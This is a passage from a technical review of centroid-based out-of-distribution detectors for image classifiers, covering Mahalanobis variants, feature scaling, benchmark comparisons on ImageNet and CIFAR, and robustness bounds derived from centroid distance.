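The first input clearly belongs to one class but is unusual in a feature unrelated to class. The second lies halfway between the classes. The ordinary Mahalanobis score doesn't distinguish between them, but the relative score flags only the second. The third input is 30 standard deviations from anything in the training set, yet its relative score is completely normal. The relative score therefore suits near outliers, for which Ren and colleagues designed it, but could miss far ones.

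When Ren and colleagues took networks pretrained on large datasets and trained them further on the normal classes, ordinary Mahalanobis distance mostly caught up with the relative version. They suspect that the extra training removes features that don't distinguish the classes, which leaves the relative version less to subtract.

### Scaling features to unit length

If the feature vectors of a class followed a Gaussian distribution in a thousand dimensions, their lengths would be nearly the same. This is because the squared length is a sum of many contributions, whose random differences largely average out. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the lengths in SwinV2-B, an image model with 1,024 features, varied far more than they would under a Gaussian distribution, both between classes and within them.

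Short feature vectors tend to get low outlier scores. For example, suppose a class centroid is at (4, 0) and, for simplicity, the distance is Euclidean. An unfamiliar input at a right angle to the centroid is 10.8 units away if its features are (0, 10), but only 4.1 if they are (0, 1). A member of the class with an unusually long feature vector, (12, 0), is 8 units away, so it looks more like an outlier than the unfamiliar input at (0, 1).

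Müller and Hein observed this pattern in SwinV2-B's Mahalanobis scores for both normal inputs and outliers. Lengthening the outliers' feature vectors improved detection, and shortening them made it worse. The pattern also explains why Mahalanobis distance fails on some plain black or single-colour images, which should be easy to detect. Such images often activate the network only weakly, so their feature vectors are short.

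Their method, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length,

$$\hat h = \frac{h}{\|h\|},$$

before estimating the centroids and the covariance matrix, and does the same to each new input. In the example, the centroid and the genuine class member both move to (1, 0), and both versions of the unfamiliar input move to (0, 1), which is 1.4 units away.

Unit-length vectors lie on a sphere, so they can't be exactly Gaussian either, but they fit the model better. Müller and Hein measured how much the variances of individual classes deviate from the shared variance. Scaling reduced this deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B. For one vision transformer trained with a different recipe, the deviation was only 0.05 before scaling and did not change. That model was one of three out of 44 for which scaling failed to improve detection. Scaling thus fixes a particular defect, which an engineer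 can check for by looking at the lengths of the training features.

A comparison by Kim and Yoon suggests that scaling features to unit length matters more than the choice of distance. Averaged over three ImageNet networks, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.802 on raw features and 0.878 on unit-length features. Replacing it with Euclidean distance on the unit-length features only lowered the AUROC to 0.874.

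### Using the distances to the other classes

All the scores so far use only the nearest class in the end. Kim and Yoon's method, MahaVar, also considers how far the input is from the others. They noticed that a normal input is usually close to one centroid and about equally far from all the rest, so its distances have a high variance across classes. An outlier tends to be moderately far from every centroid, which gives a lower variance. Their outlier score, calculated on unit-length features, is

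$$\min_c M_c(\hat h) - \alpha \operatorname{Var}_c\!\left[M_c(\hat h)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the variance.

Suppose one input has squared distances of 2, 10 and 10 to three centroids, and another has 2, 3 and 4. The nearest centroid is equally close in both cases, but the variances of the squared distances are 14.2 and 0.67. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the scores are 0.6 and 1.9, so the second input looks more like an outlier.

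Neural collapse gives a reason to expect this. If the $C$ centroids are all a distance $K$ apart and a normal input sits exactly on one of them, its squared Euclidean distances are one 0 and $C - 1$ copies of $K^2$. Their variance is

$$\frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2}.$$

Kim and Yoon prove that the variance stays near this value when normal inputs lie close to their centroid rather than on it, and that it exceeds the variance of any outlier whose features are nearly at right angles to all the centroids. The second result covers outliers that resemble no class, but an outlier with the same features as a class gets the same variance as that class's members.

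Under this formula, the variance also shrinks as classes are added, because one small distance has less effect among many large ones. The variance is $0.09K^4$ with 10 classes and about $0.001K^4$ with 1,000, so no single value of $\alpha$ can suit every classifier. Variance alone is a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.599 on ImageNet, so it works only as a correction to the nearest distance.

### When k-means centroids replace class means

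Running k-means within each class can help when a class forms several clumps, such as daylight and night photographs of cats. Without labels, an engineer can run it on the whole training set instead.

*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) presents a detector that needs no labels. The network is trained to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and different features to different images. The method then scales the features to unit length, divides them into clusters with k-means, and computes a mean and covariance matrix for each cluster. An image's outlier score is its smallest Mahalanobis distance to any cluster.

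Adding clusters improved detection in the first three blocks of SSD's network but worsened it in the last block, which gave the best results overall. The final version of SSD therefore uses a single cluster, so it doesn't need k-means and measures distance only to the mean of the entire training set. It uses a single cluster even when the network is trained with labels, because this detected outliers better than class means did.

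This is surprising, since the distance to a single cluster is the same kind of quantity as the background distance $M_0$ that Ren and colleagues subtract as a nuisance term. In the example with two classes, the input halfway between them would get the most normal score possible. Unit-length features probably explain much of the difference. If an input's features point towards no class, their vector must still have length 1, so it can't lie in the middle. It has to point in some other direction, where the training features may vary little, making the Mahalanobis distance large.

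Lehmann and Ebner (2022), in *Calculating the Credibility of Test Samples at Inference*, use cluster membership instead of distance. At each of several layers, they compress the training features to two dimensions and run k-means on the result. They try numbers of clusters close to the number of classes and keep the one that separates the clusters best. For each cluster, they record which classes it contains, leaving out any class that makes up less than a small share of the cluster, such as 5%.

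A new input falls into one cluster per layer. If no class is present in all of those clusters, the input's credibility is 0. For example, an image gets a credibility of 0 if it falls among cats and dogs at an early layer and among trucks at a later one. For each class that is present in all of the clusters, Lehmann and Ebner calculate the share of held-back normal inputs of that class that fell into the same cluster as the new input at each layer. They average each class's shares over the layers, giving more weight to layers whose clusters consist mostly of one class, and take the highest average as the credibility.

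K-means assigns every input to some cluster, however far away it is. An input far outside the training data can therefore receive full credibility if it lands in clusters of the same class at every layer. A distance threshold would prevent this. Lehmann and Ebner's method is faster than Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, an earlier method that searches the training set for similar examples at every layer. In their comparison on the test images of handwritten digits, it took about 24 seconds and Deep k-Nearest Neighbors took 304.

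### Nearest neighbours instead of centroids

The main alternative to centroids is to compare an input with individual training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales the penultimate features to unit length and uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example as the outlier score:

$$r_k(\hat h) = \|\hat h - \hat h_{(k)}\|,$$

where $\hat h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest of all the training feature vectors. No Gaussian assumption is necessary, and a class can have any shape.

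Suppose again that half the cats have features around (0, 5) and half around (4, 9). An input at the class centroid, (2, 7), has a centroid distance of 0, whether Euclidean or Mahalanobis. But the nearest cats are about 2.8 units away without scaling, so a nearest-neighbour score can detect that the input lies in a gap.

With $k = 1$, a single stray training example makes nearby inputs look normal. But if $k$ is larger than the number of examples in a small class, the $k$-th neighbour belongs to a different class, so normal inputs from the small class look like outliers.

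*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold for this score in the usual way, by choosing what share of normal inputs to accept.

The drawback is that the detector must store and search the features of every training image. ImageNet has more than a million training images, so for a network with 1,024 features the detector must keep over a billion numbers. The Mahalanobis score needs about two million, half for the 1,000 centroids and half for the covariance matrix.

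*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by converting a nearest-neighbour distance and a Mahalanobis distance to logarithmic scores and adding them. The combination worked best when the nearest-neighbour distance used features from the penultimate layer and the Mahalanobis distance used the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer. Those extreme values retain some of the information about magnitude that scaling to unit length discards.

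### Estimating the covariance matrix

The Mahalanobis formula requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when there are too few examples for the number of features. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, while the networks of Lee and colleagues have up to 512 features, so a separate matrix for each class would have no inverse. This is a practical reason to share one matrix across classes, in addition to the theoretical one.

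Another solution is to make the estimate less extreme. Rajasekaran and colleagues add a constant to every variance. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, adding 1 gives 5 and 1.25, so the distances for a shift of 2 change from 1 and 4 to about 0.9 and 1.8. If the constant is very large, all directions count almost equally and the ranking becomes that of Euclidean distance. Sehwag and colleagues use a related technique called shrinkage in a version of SSD that also estimates the covariance of the outliers from five examples per outlier class. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, shrinkage accounted for most of the improvement over the version without example outliers.

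Stray examples in the training set can distort the matrix too. If 100 feature vectors have a variance of 0.25 in some direction and one more lies 10 units from their mean along it, the variance rises to about 1.2. A shift of 2 in that direction then has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.8 instead of 4, so outliers there are harder to detect.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, try to correct this distortion separately for each new input. They take the part of its feature vector that lies in directions where the training data vary little, call it $f$, and replace $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma - ff^\top$. Their explanation is that a smaller variance in the direction of $f$ makes the distance more sensitive there. However, they also expect $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$ to be much larger than 1, and in that case the new matrix has a negative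 variance in at least one direction. The formula for inverting such a matrix,

$$(\Sigma - ff^\top)^{-1} = \Sigma^{-1} - \frac{\Sigma^{-1}ff^\top\Sigma^{-1}}{f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f - 1},$$

then subtracts something from the original squared distance, so the distance shrinks or stays the same. If the method improves detection, it must be for a different reason, perhaps because it removes part of the effect of feature length.

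A simpler option is to discard some directions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier keep only the directions with the largest variance before calculating any score. Choosing these directions from the whole training set generally worked best on convolutional networks, while choosing them from the training images of the predicted class worked better on fine-tuned vision transformers. It is not settled which directions matter. Ren and colleagues found the useful differences in the directions with the most variance, whereas Sehwag and colleagues found those directions the least useful. The two groups used different networks and swapped the roles of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so both results may be correct.

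### Which layer and which class

Lee and colleagues calculated a separate score at the end of each block of the network, after averaging the features over all positions in the image. Earlier layers often detected outliers better than the last one, presumably because they retain details that don't matter for the class, so Lee and colleagues combined the scores in a weighted sum. Müller and Hein note that researchers have since switched to using only the penultimate layer.

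Most of the scores above use the nearest centroid rather than the predicted class's centroid. The result for the input at (4, 3.5) in the first toy network depended on this choice, but for most normal inputs the distance is the same either way. If softmax and the nearest-centroid rule are each right 95% of the time, they must agree on at least 90% of inputs. When they disagree, the predicted class's centroid is farther away, so a detector that uses it flags some additional inputs at the same threshold, which may help find mistakes.

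### Choices that need example outliers

Euclidean distance, cosine distance, Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and Mahalanobis++ have no settings to tune once the layer is chosen. Setting the threshold requires only normal inputs.

Besides the layer weights, the full method of Lee and colleagues has a step that changes every pixel of the input by a small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction moves the features towards the nearest centroid. This helps if normal inputs move further towards their nearest centroid than outliers do. Lee and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ and the weights using 1,000 normal images and 1,000 outliers from the same source as the test outliers.

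For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers and a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs, these additions raised the share of outliers caught from 54.5% with the plain Mahalanobis score to 96.4% with the full method. When Lee and colleagues replaced the example outliers with adversarial images, which anyone can generate from normal ones, the share fell to 75.8%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. Much of the method's success on house numbers therefore depended on knowing in advance what the outliers would look like. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out the weighted combination of layers for this reason.

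Kim and Yoon also used example outliers to tune MahaVar's $\alpha$, but most of the outlier sets in their test were different from the one used for tuning. The best values for their three ImageNet networks were between 0.05 and 0.1. For one of them, raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 reduced the AUROC on the tuning set from 0.928 to 0.893. They also tried a ratio-based version that needs no $\alpha$, and it did about equally well on the one network for which they report it.

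Other choices also depend on outliers, though less obviously. Sehwag and colleagues chose a single cluster, and Rajasekaran and colleagues chose a constant of 1, after comparing AUROCs, which require outliers to calculate. The length of training can matter too. On a task with bacterial DNA, Ren and colleagues saw the AUROC of ordinary Mahalanobis distance rise to 0.66 early in training and then fall to 0.53, while the classifier kept improving. An engineer without example outliers could not notice the decline and would probably keep the more accurate classifier.

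## How well does it detect out-of-distribution inputs?

On standard image benchmarks, the best centroid scores are now among the strongest post-hoc detectors, particularly for inputs that are clearly unlike the training data. They miss many inputs from unseen classes that resemble the training classes. Scores based on softmax, energy or nearest neighbours usually miss more of these inputs, but not on every network or dataset.

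### How class means fell behind and caught up

Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis score in 2018, testing it on networks trained on small images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier recount that researchers at first found it unstable on ImageNet. In 2022, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* reported that the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example cut FPR95 on ImageNet by 24.77 percentage points compared with a Mahalanobis baseline. These results suggested that class means were too crude a summary of the training data.

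Scaling features to unit length changed that. Müller and Hein compared detectors on 44 ImageNet networks, using the same five sets of outliers for each. These were the average results:

| Score | Average FPR95 |
| --- | --- |
| Energy | 53.0% |
| Top softmax probability | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis, raw features | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ (unit-length features) | 34.9% |

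The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, so it depends on the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them. Mahalanobis++ beat every other method on 30 of the 44 networks. Its biggest gain over the raw version was on a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, that had learned to give similar features to images of the same class. FPR95 on that network fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, slightly below the nearest-neighbour score's 47.0%.

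### Near and far outliers

An average over five sets of outliers mixes easy cases with hard ones. OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) is a public leaderboard covering more than 35 methods and combinations of methods, and many later papers follow its test protocol. In its ImageNet benchmark, the far outliers are plants (iNaturalist), surfaces (Textures) and varied photographs (OpenImage-O). The near outliers (NINCO and SSB-hard) belong to classes that resemble ImageNet's own.

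Kim and Yoon applied this protocol to a ResNet-50 and two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B. Averaging their results within each group gives:

| Score | Near: AUROC | Near: FPR95 | Far: AUROC | Far: FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top softmax probability | 0.748 | 78.4% | 0.847 | 58.4% |
| Energy | 0.668 | 82.3% | 0.781 | 62.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.737 | 82.3% | 0.898 | 50.3% |
| Mahalanobis, raw features | 0.712 | 79.4% | 0.862 | 51.8% |
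| Mahalanobis++ | 0.785 | 70.2% | 0.939 | 32.2% |
| MahaVar | 0.800 | 67.5% | 0.944 | 29.6% |

On raw features, Mahalanobis distance beats softmax on far outliers but trails it on near ones. Rajasekaran and colleagues likewise call it effective for far outliers and unsatisfactory for near ones. On unit-length features it beats softmax on both, and MahaVar, which also uses the variance of the distances across classes, does slightly better. But MahaVar still accepts two thirds of the near outliers at a threshold that rejects one normal image in 20. The gap between near and far outliers is largest for the ResNet-50, where Mahalanobis++ accepts 7.8% of the textures but 86.2% of SSB-hard.

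Which score is better can also depend on which of the two near sets is used. For a SwinV2-B pretrained on a larger dataset, Müller and Hein found that Mahalanobis++ accepted fewer NINCO images than the energy score did (31.3% versus 38.3%) but more SSB-hard images (62.0% versus 47.8%).

Centroid scores have less of an advantage on small images. These are the average AUROCs from Kim and Yoon for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes:

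| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top softmax probability | 0.872 | 0.913 | 0.804 | 0.779 |
| Energy | 0.866 | 0.919 | 0.808 | 0.800 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.898 | 0.928 | 0.782 | 0.784 |
| Mahalanobis, raw features | 0.865 | 0.889 | 0.597 | 0.704 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.887 | 0.919 | 0.799 | 0.842 |
| MahaVar | 0.892 | 0.921 | 0.800 | 0.857 |

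Nearest-neighbour scores perform best on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the energy score performs best on near outliers by a slight margin, while the centroid scores on unit-length features are clearly best on far ones. Rajasekaran and colleagues combined nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores and reached 0.911 on the near outliers for CIFAR-10, higher than any score in the table.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a similar pattern with 22 scores and more training methods. They sorted outlier sets into near, mid and far groups by measuring each set's distance from the training data in the features of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, rather than by hand. For each group, they identified the best score and any statistically tied with it. On convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit won most often for near outliers. For more distant outliers, the winners included CTM, a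 kind of centroid distance that uses the cosine similarity between an input's features and the typical features of its class. Mahalanobis++ was rarely among the winners on these small-image datasets. On ImageNet it was the best score more often than any other, but in only 34% of cases.

The hardest near outliers come from ImageNet itself, because the people who labelled it had already mistaken them for ImageNet classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) confirmed 655 wrongly labelled validation images that show no ImageNet class at all. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, but is labelled "electric ray". The paper tested 21 post-hoc scores on each of eight classifiers. The lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, from relative Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features. Mahalanobis variants with unit-length features did best on six of the eight classifiers, but their leads were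 small, such as 2.1 points on a ResNet-50.

### Why the ranking changes with the network

A detector that does best on one network can do poorly on another. SCALE multiplies an input's features by a factor that depends on its largest activations, then calculates the energy score. In Kim and Yoon's tests, it had the best average AUROC on ResNet-50, with 0.904 against 0.882 for MahaVar, but on Swin-B it dropped to 0.636 while MahaVar reached 0.895. A related method, ASH-S, dropped from 0.897 on ResNet-50 to 0.232 on Swin-B, where it usually rated outliers as more normal than in-distribution images.

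Centroid distance is less erratic, but the training recipe alone can change its results a lot. Müller and Hein tested two versions of the same vision transformer, ViT-B, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. The versions are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 84.5% and 85.1%. On the first, Mahalanobis distance on raw features had an FPR95 of 25.7%, better than the 54.3% for nearest neighbours. On the second, nearest neighbours did better, with 47.5% compared with 54.2% for Mahalanobis distance.

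Papers disagree about whether scaling features to unit length improves detection. For a ResNet-50, Müller and Hein report that it raised the average FPR95 slightly, from 49.5% to 52.0%, whereas Kim and Yoon report a drop from 83.9% to 45.1%. Both papers used the same five sources of outliers but took their networks from different software libraries, so different training recipes probably explain most of the gap.

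Most scores detect outliers better when the network is pretrained on more data. In Müller and Hein's comparison, a large ConvNeXtV2, a modern convolutional network, had an FPR95 of 36.2% with Mahalanobis++ and 58.6% with softmax when trained on ImageNet alone. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k lowered these to 18.8% and 35.0%, probably because the network must learn features for many more kinds of object.

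Detection also depends on whether a model is trained further after pretraining. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared pretrained vision models with and without further training on ImageNet. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, helped most in the models without further training, and sometimes made them as good at detection as their fine-tuned versions. This supports Ren and colleagues' suspicion that fine-tuning removes features unrelated to the classes.

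A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it detects outliers. Janiak and colleagues found that a model often detected outliers no better than another that was more than 10 points less accurate. There is still some link, since the most accurate of the 44 networks Müller and Hein tested also had the lowest FPR95, 17.7%. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment with 56 differently trained ResNet-50s in which the average AUROC rose with accuracy up to a point, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularization, such as training on blends of two images.

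### What predicts that Mahalanobis distance will fail

The clearest known cause of failure is uneven feature length, which makes inputs with short feature vectors look normal. Müller and Hein tested this with 17 kinds of synthetic image that should be trivial to detect, such as noise. A detector failed a test if it accepted at least 10% of the images of that kind as normal. Mahalanobis distance on raw features failed 5 tests with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP-pretrained transformer, but it failed none when the features were scaled to unit length.

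Feature length doesn't explain everything, because results still differ greatly between networks after scaling. Janiak and colleagues looked for other properties of the normal features that go along with good detection. They found two that work best in combination:

- **Local intrinsic dimensionality**, $m$, is roughly the number of directions in which features vary within a small neighbourhood. They estimated it from each point's 50 nearest neighbours.
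- **Spectral slope**, $|s|$, describes how steeply the variance within classes drops from the directions where features vary most to those where they vary least.

Mahalanobis distance and its variants tended to work better when the product $m|s|$ was lower, so neither $m$ nor $|s|$ is enough alone to predict detection. For example, the rule predicts similar detection for a network with $m = 20$ and $|s| = 1.5$ and one with $m = 10$ and $|s| = 3$, because both products are 30.

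An engineer can calculate the product without any outliers, and Janiak and colleagues use it to decide how strongly to rescale the features. They divide each vector by a power of its length,

$$\phi_\beta(h) = \frac{h}{\|h\|^\beta}.$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ scales them all to unit length. With $\beta = 0.5$, vectors of length 100 and 25 shrink to 10 and 5, so the ratio of their lengths falls from 4 to 2. Using this product to choose $\beta$ for each network usually gave better detection than fixing $\beta$ at 0 or 1. The evidence for the product is a correlation across models, which may not hold for a new kind of network.

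In the same paper, Janiak and colleagues recalculated the distance with only some of the directions. Some models came close to their best result with just a few high-variance directions, while others needed nearly all of them. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k did best mainly with low-variance directions. The useful directions therefore seem to depend on the network, and this may settle the disagreement between Ren and colleagues and Sehwag and colleagues over whether they are the high-variance ones.

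Kim and Yoon suggest a simpler check for MahaVar, comparing the number of features with the number of classes. MahaVar's AUROC was about 0.012 higher than that of Mahalanobis++ on ResNet-50 and Swin-B, which have 2,048 and 1,024 features for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but 0.003 higher on ViT-B, which has only 768 features.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple model to shortlist the best detectors for a network, using eight measurements of neural collapse in its training features and weights. They fitted the model on one type of convolutional network, VGG-13, and applied it to another, ResNet-18. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice. But on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, the shortlist did about as well as a random one of the same length. Nobody has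 shown a dependable way to choose a detector for large modern networks from measurements of collapse alone.

### How far to trust the comparisons

#### Tuning on outliers

As described earlier, the full method of Lee and colleagues depended heavily on example outliers. Newer benchmarks reduce this problem by providing separate outliers for tuning, but the choice of tuning set still matters. Kim and Yoon set MahaVar's weight for CIFAR-10 using small photographs from Tiny ImageNet. MahaVar's average FPR95 was then 45.6%, compared with 49.6% for Mahalanobis++. It did better on handwritten digits (8.9% compared with 28.7%) but worse on house numbers (83.9% compared with 60.2%).

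Mahalanobis++ has nothing to tune, so its lead over tuned competitors is more convincing. However, one of those competitors, the nearest-neighbour score, may be better than this comparison suggests, because Kim and Yoon ran it on a random 1% of the training images, which for CIFAR-100 leaves about five images per class.

*Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) tests whether changes in an image's features from layer to layer add information to Mahalanobis++. Its evaluation is stricter because it uses no outliers to fit the method, choose a detector or weight the scores.

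#### Outliers that aren't foreign

Müller and Hein point out that, according to an earlier inspection, most of the outlier sets in OpenOOD contain objects from the training classes. Suppose that 10% of the images in an outlier set really show ImageNet classes. A perfect detector would accept 95% of those images, as its threshold requires, and none of the others. Its FPR95 would be 9.5% instead of zero, and a worse detector could get a lower FPR95 by rejecting more of the ImageNet images for some irrelevant reason. On NINCO, which people checked image by image, scaling features to unit length lowered the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance by 10.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 points over all five sets, so the benefit is not an artefact of contaminated data.

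The opposite error also occurs, because some of the supposedly normal test images are outliers. At its usual threshold, the best detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested rejects about 230 of their 655 mislabelled images. A standard evaluation would count those as false alarms, along with about 2,400 images that really are normal.

Pretraining creates a third kind of overlap. The test sets SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD both take their classes from ImageNet-21k, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k may have learned those "unseen" classes from labeled examples before it was trained on ImageNet. It may still detect them only because they are missing from the final list of classes. That is useful in practice, but the results are weaker evidence of how well the network detects objects it has never encountered, and comparing it with a network trained only on ImageNet is not a fair test of the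 detector.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a mistake in building near-outlier tests. An evaluator designates one of the training classes as the outlier class but leaves its images in the data used to fit the detector. The supposed outliers then have their own centroid, so they look normal to a centroid score. The result does not measure how the detector would treat a class that was really absent from that data.

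#### Averages that hide weak cases

A detector with an acceptable AUROC can still perform very badly at a particular threshold. For the CIFAR-10 network tested by Kim and Yoon, raw Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.866 on handwritten digits, but its FPR95 is 98.4%, which means that a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepts 98.4% of the digits.

Grouping outliers too coarsely can also hide differences between scores. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that eight scores tied for first place when they used a single "far" group. When they separated mid from far outliers, one score ranked first alone on the mid group, and two others tied for first on the far group. Their comparison also leaves out normal images that the classifier gets wrong, so rejecting those images doesn't improve a score's result. Most other benchmarks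 include them, which makes their results hard to compare with this study's.

### Familiar objects under slightly different conditions

Centroid distance can also flag inputs that the classifier gets right. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images still rejects one in 20. For a SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein found that these rejected images came from 634 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with raw features and from 728 with unit-length features. If every image had the same chance of rejection, they would come from roughly 900 classes. Some classes therefore have a false-alarm rate far above the overall 5%.

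Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on full-spectrum detection, which counts images of known classes as normal even if they come from a new camera, were taken in fog or have a different artistic style. The detectors did considerably worse there than in the standard test, because many of these shifted images had scores like those of outliers. Suppose normal cats lie about 2 units from their centroid, the threshold is 3, and fog moves a cat's features to a distance of 3.5. The classifier may still correctly answer "cat", but the detector rejects the image. Raising the threshold to 4 would fix this, but the detector would then also accept every unfamiliar object between 3 and 4.

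This sensitivity can even raise a detector's score on standard benchmarks. Their outliers often come from a different collection of photographs than the normal images, and Rozumnyi and colleagues warn that a detector can tell the two apart by differences unrelated to the objects. Such a detector would do well on the benchmark but reject familiar objects when the camera or the weather changed. The 655 mislabelled ImageNet images avoid this problem because they went through the same selection as the normal ones, which may partly explain why all detectors do so badly on them.

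## Does closeness to a centroid guarantee a robust prediction?

Closeness to a centroid guarantees a robust prediction only if small changes to the input can't move the features far. An attacker changes pixels, but centroid distance is measured between feature vectors, so a guarantee needs a bound relating the two. If the feature map $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, a change $\Delta$ to the input moves the features $f(x)$ by at most $L\|\Delta\|$. With $L = 5$, moving the features by 10 units takes an input change of size 2 or more.

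### A bound that depends on where the attack lands

Hess and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant in their Theorem 2, a lower limit on the size of any change that alters a prediction. Suppose the network assigns $x$ to class $k$ and the altered input $\tilde x = x + \Delta$ to class $l$, and let $Z_k$ and $Z_l$ be the centroids of the two classes. The altered features can't be further from $Z_k$ than the original distance plus the movement:

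$$\|f(\tilde x) - Z_k\| \leq \|f(x) - Z_k\| + L\|\Delta\|.$$

The straight path from $Z_k$ to $Z_l$ is also no longer than a detour through $f(\tilde x)$:

$$\|Z_l - Z_k\| \leq \|f(\tilde x) - Z_k\| + \|f(\tilde x) - Z_l\|.$$

Inserting the first inequality into the second and solving for $\|\Delta\|$ gives the theorem:

$$\|\Delta\| \geq \frac{\|Z_l - Z_k\| - \|f(\tilde x) - Z_l\| - \|f(x) - Z_k\|}{L}.$$

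The theorem can't certify a prediction, because the middle term in the numerator depends on where an attack moves the input's features, which a defender doesn't know in advance. Suppose the centroids are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), $L = 5$, and the input's features are exactly at the first centroid. If the attack moves them to the second centroid, the theorem gives a minimum input change of 2. If it moves them just across the boundary, to (5.1, 0), the minimum is 1.02. If it moves them to (5.1, 20), they are 20.6 units from the second centroid and the minimum is −2.1, which sets no limit, even though the features have moved more than 20 units.

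The proof also never uses the fact that the prediction changed, which is the most useful piece of information. Both inequalities hold for any two inputs and any two points $Z_k$ and $Z_l$.

Hess and colleagues use the theorem to give three possible explanations for fragile predictions: the Lipschitz constant is large, the centroids are close together, or either the original or the altered input is far from its centroid. In the example, if a change of size 0.5 alters a prediction, the two inputs' distances from their centroids must add up to at least 7.5, but the theorem doesn't rule out that the original input was on its centroid.

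### Half the gap between centroids

A classifier that picks the nearest centroid allows a better bound. To change its prediction from $k$ to $l$, the altered features must be at least as close to $Z_l$ as to $Z_k$. We can therefore replace $\|f(\tilde x) - Z_l\|$ in the second inequality with the larger $\|f(\tilde x) - Z_k\|$, which gives

$$\|f(\tilde x) - Z_k\| \geq \tfrac12\|Z_l - Z_k\|.$$

Together with the first inequality, this yields

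$$\|\Delta\| \geq \frac{\tfrac12\|Z_l - Z_k\| - \|f(x) - Z_k\|}{L}.$$

The right-hand side no longer includes the landing point, so a defender can calculate it before any attack. With more than two classes, the relevant gap is to the nearest other centroid. In the example, an input on its centroid is safe against every change smaller than 1. An input whose prediction flips under a change of 0.5 must start at least 2.5 units from its centroid, which Theorem 2 alone did not establish. This is a limited version of claim 2, that fragile inputs lie far from their centroids.

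The bound applies to whichever classifier uses the centroids. If the centroids are class means, it applies to the prediction of the nearest-class-mean rule. It applies to an ordinary softmax prediction only if the centroids are the points that Hess and colleagues build from the last layer's weights, which may be far from the class means.

### Distance and feature margin

The half-gap bound assumes that the input has already moved straight towards the other centroid, which is the worst case. What an attacker has to overcome is the feature margin, the distance from the feature vector to the nearest decision boundary. With centroids at (0, 0) and (10, 0), the boundary is the vertical line where the first feature equals 5. These are the guarantees for four inputs of the first class, again with $L = 5$:

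| Features | Distance to own centroid | Feature margin | Radius from half-gap bound | Radius from feature margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | 8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| (−20, 0) | 20 | 25 | none | 5.0 |

Distance from a centroid does not by itself make a prediction fragile. The first three inputs are equally far from their centroid, but the third has four times the guaranteed radius of the first. The fourth is by far the farthest from the centroid, so a centroid detector would flag it, yet it has the largest guaranteed radius of the four.

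If $D$ is the gap between the centroids, $r$ the distance to the input's own centroid and $\theta$ the angle between the input's deviation and the direction of the other centroid, the margin is

$$\frac{D}{2} - r\cos\theta.$$

The margin therefore lies between $D/2 - r$ and $D/2 + r$, so an input close to the centroid must have a margin near $D/2$, while one far away can have almost any margin. Direction matters more as the number of features grows. In a network with 512 features, a deviation of length 3 in a random direction would typically change the margin by only about 0.13, because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. Real deviations aren't random, but a large part of an input's distance from the centroid may still have no effect on the margin.

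Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*, derive the same guarantee without mentioning angles. For two classes with centroids $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and an input nearer to $\mu_1$, their Proposition 1 states that no change $\delta$ alters the prediction if

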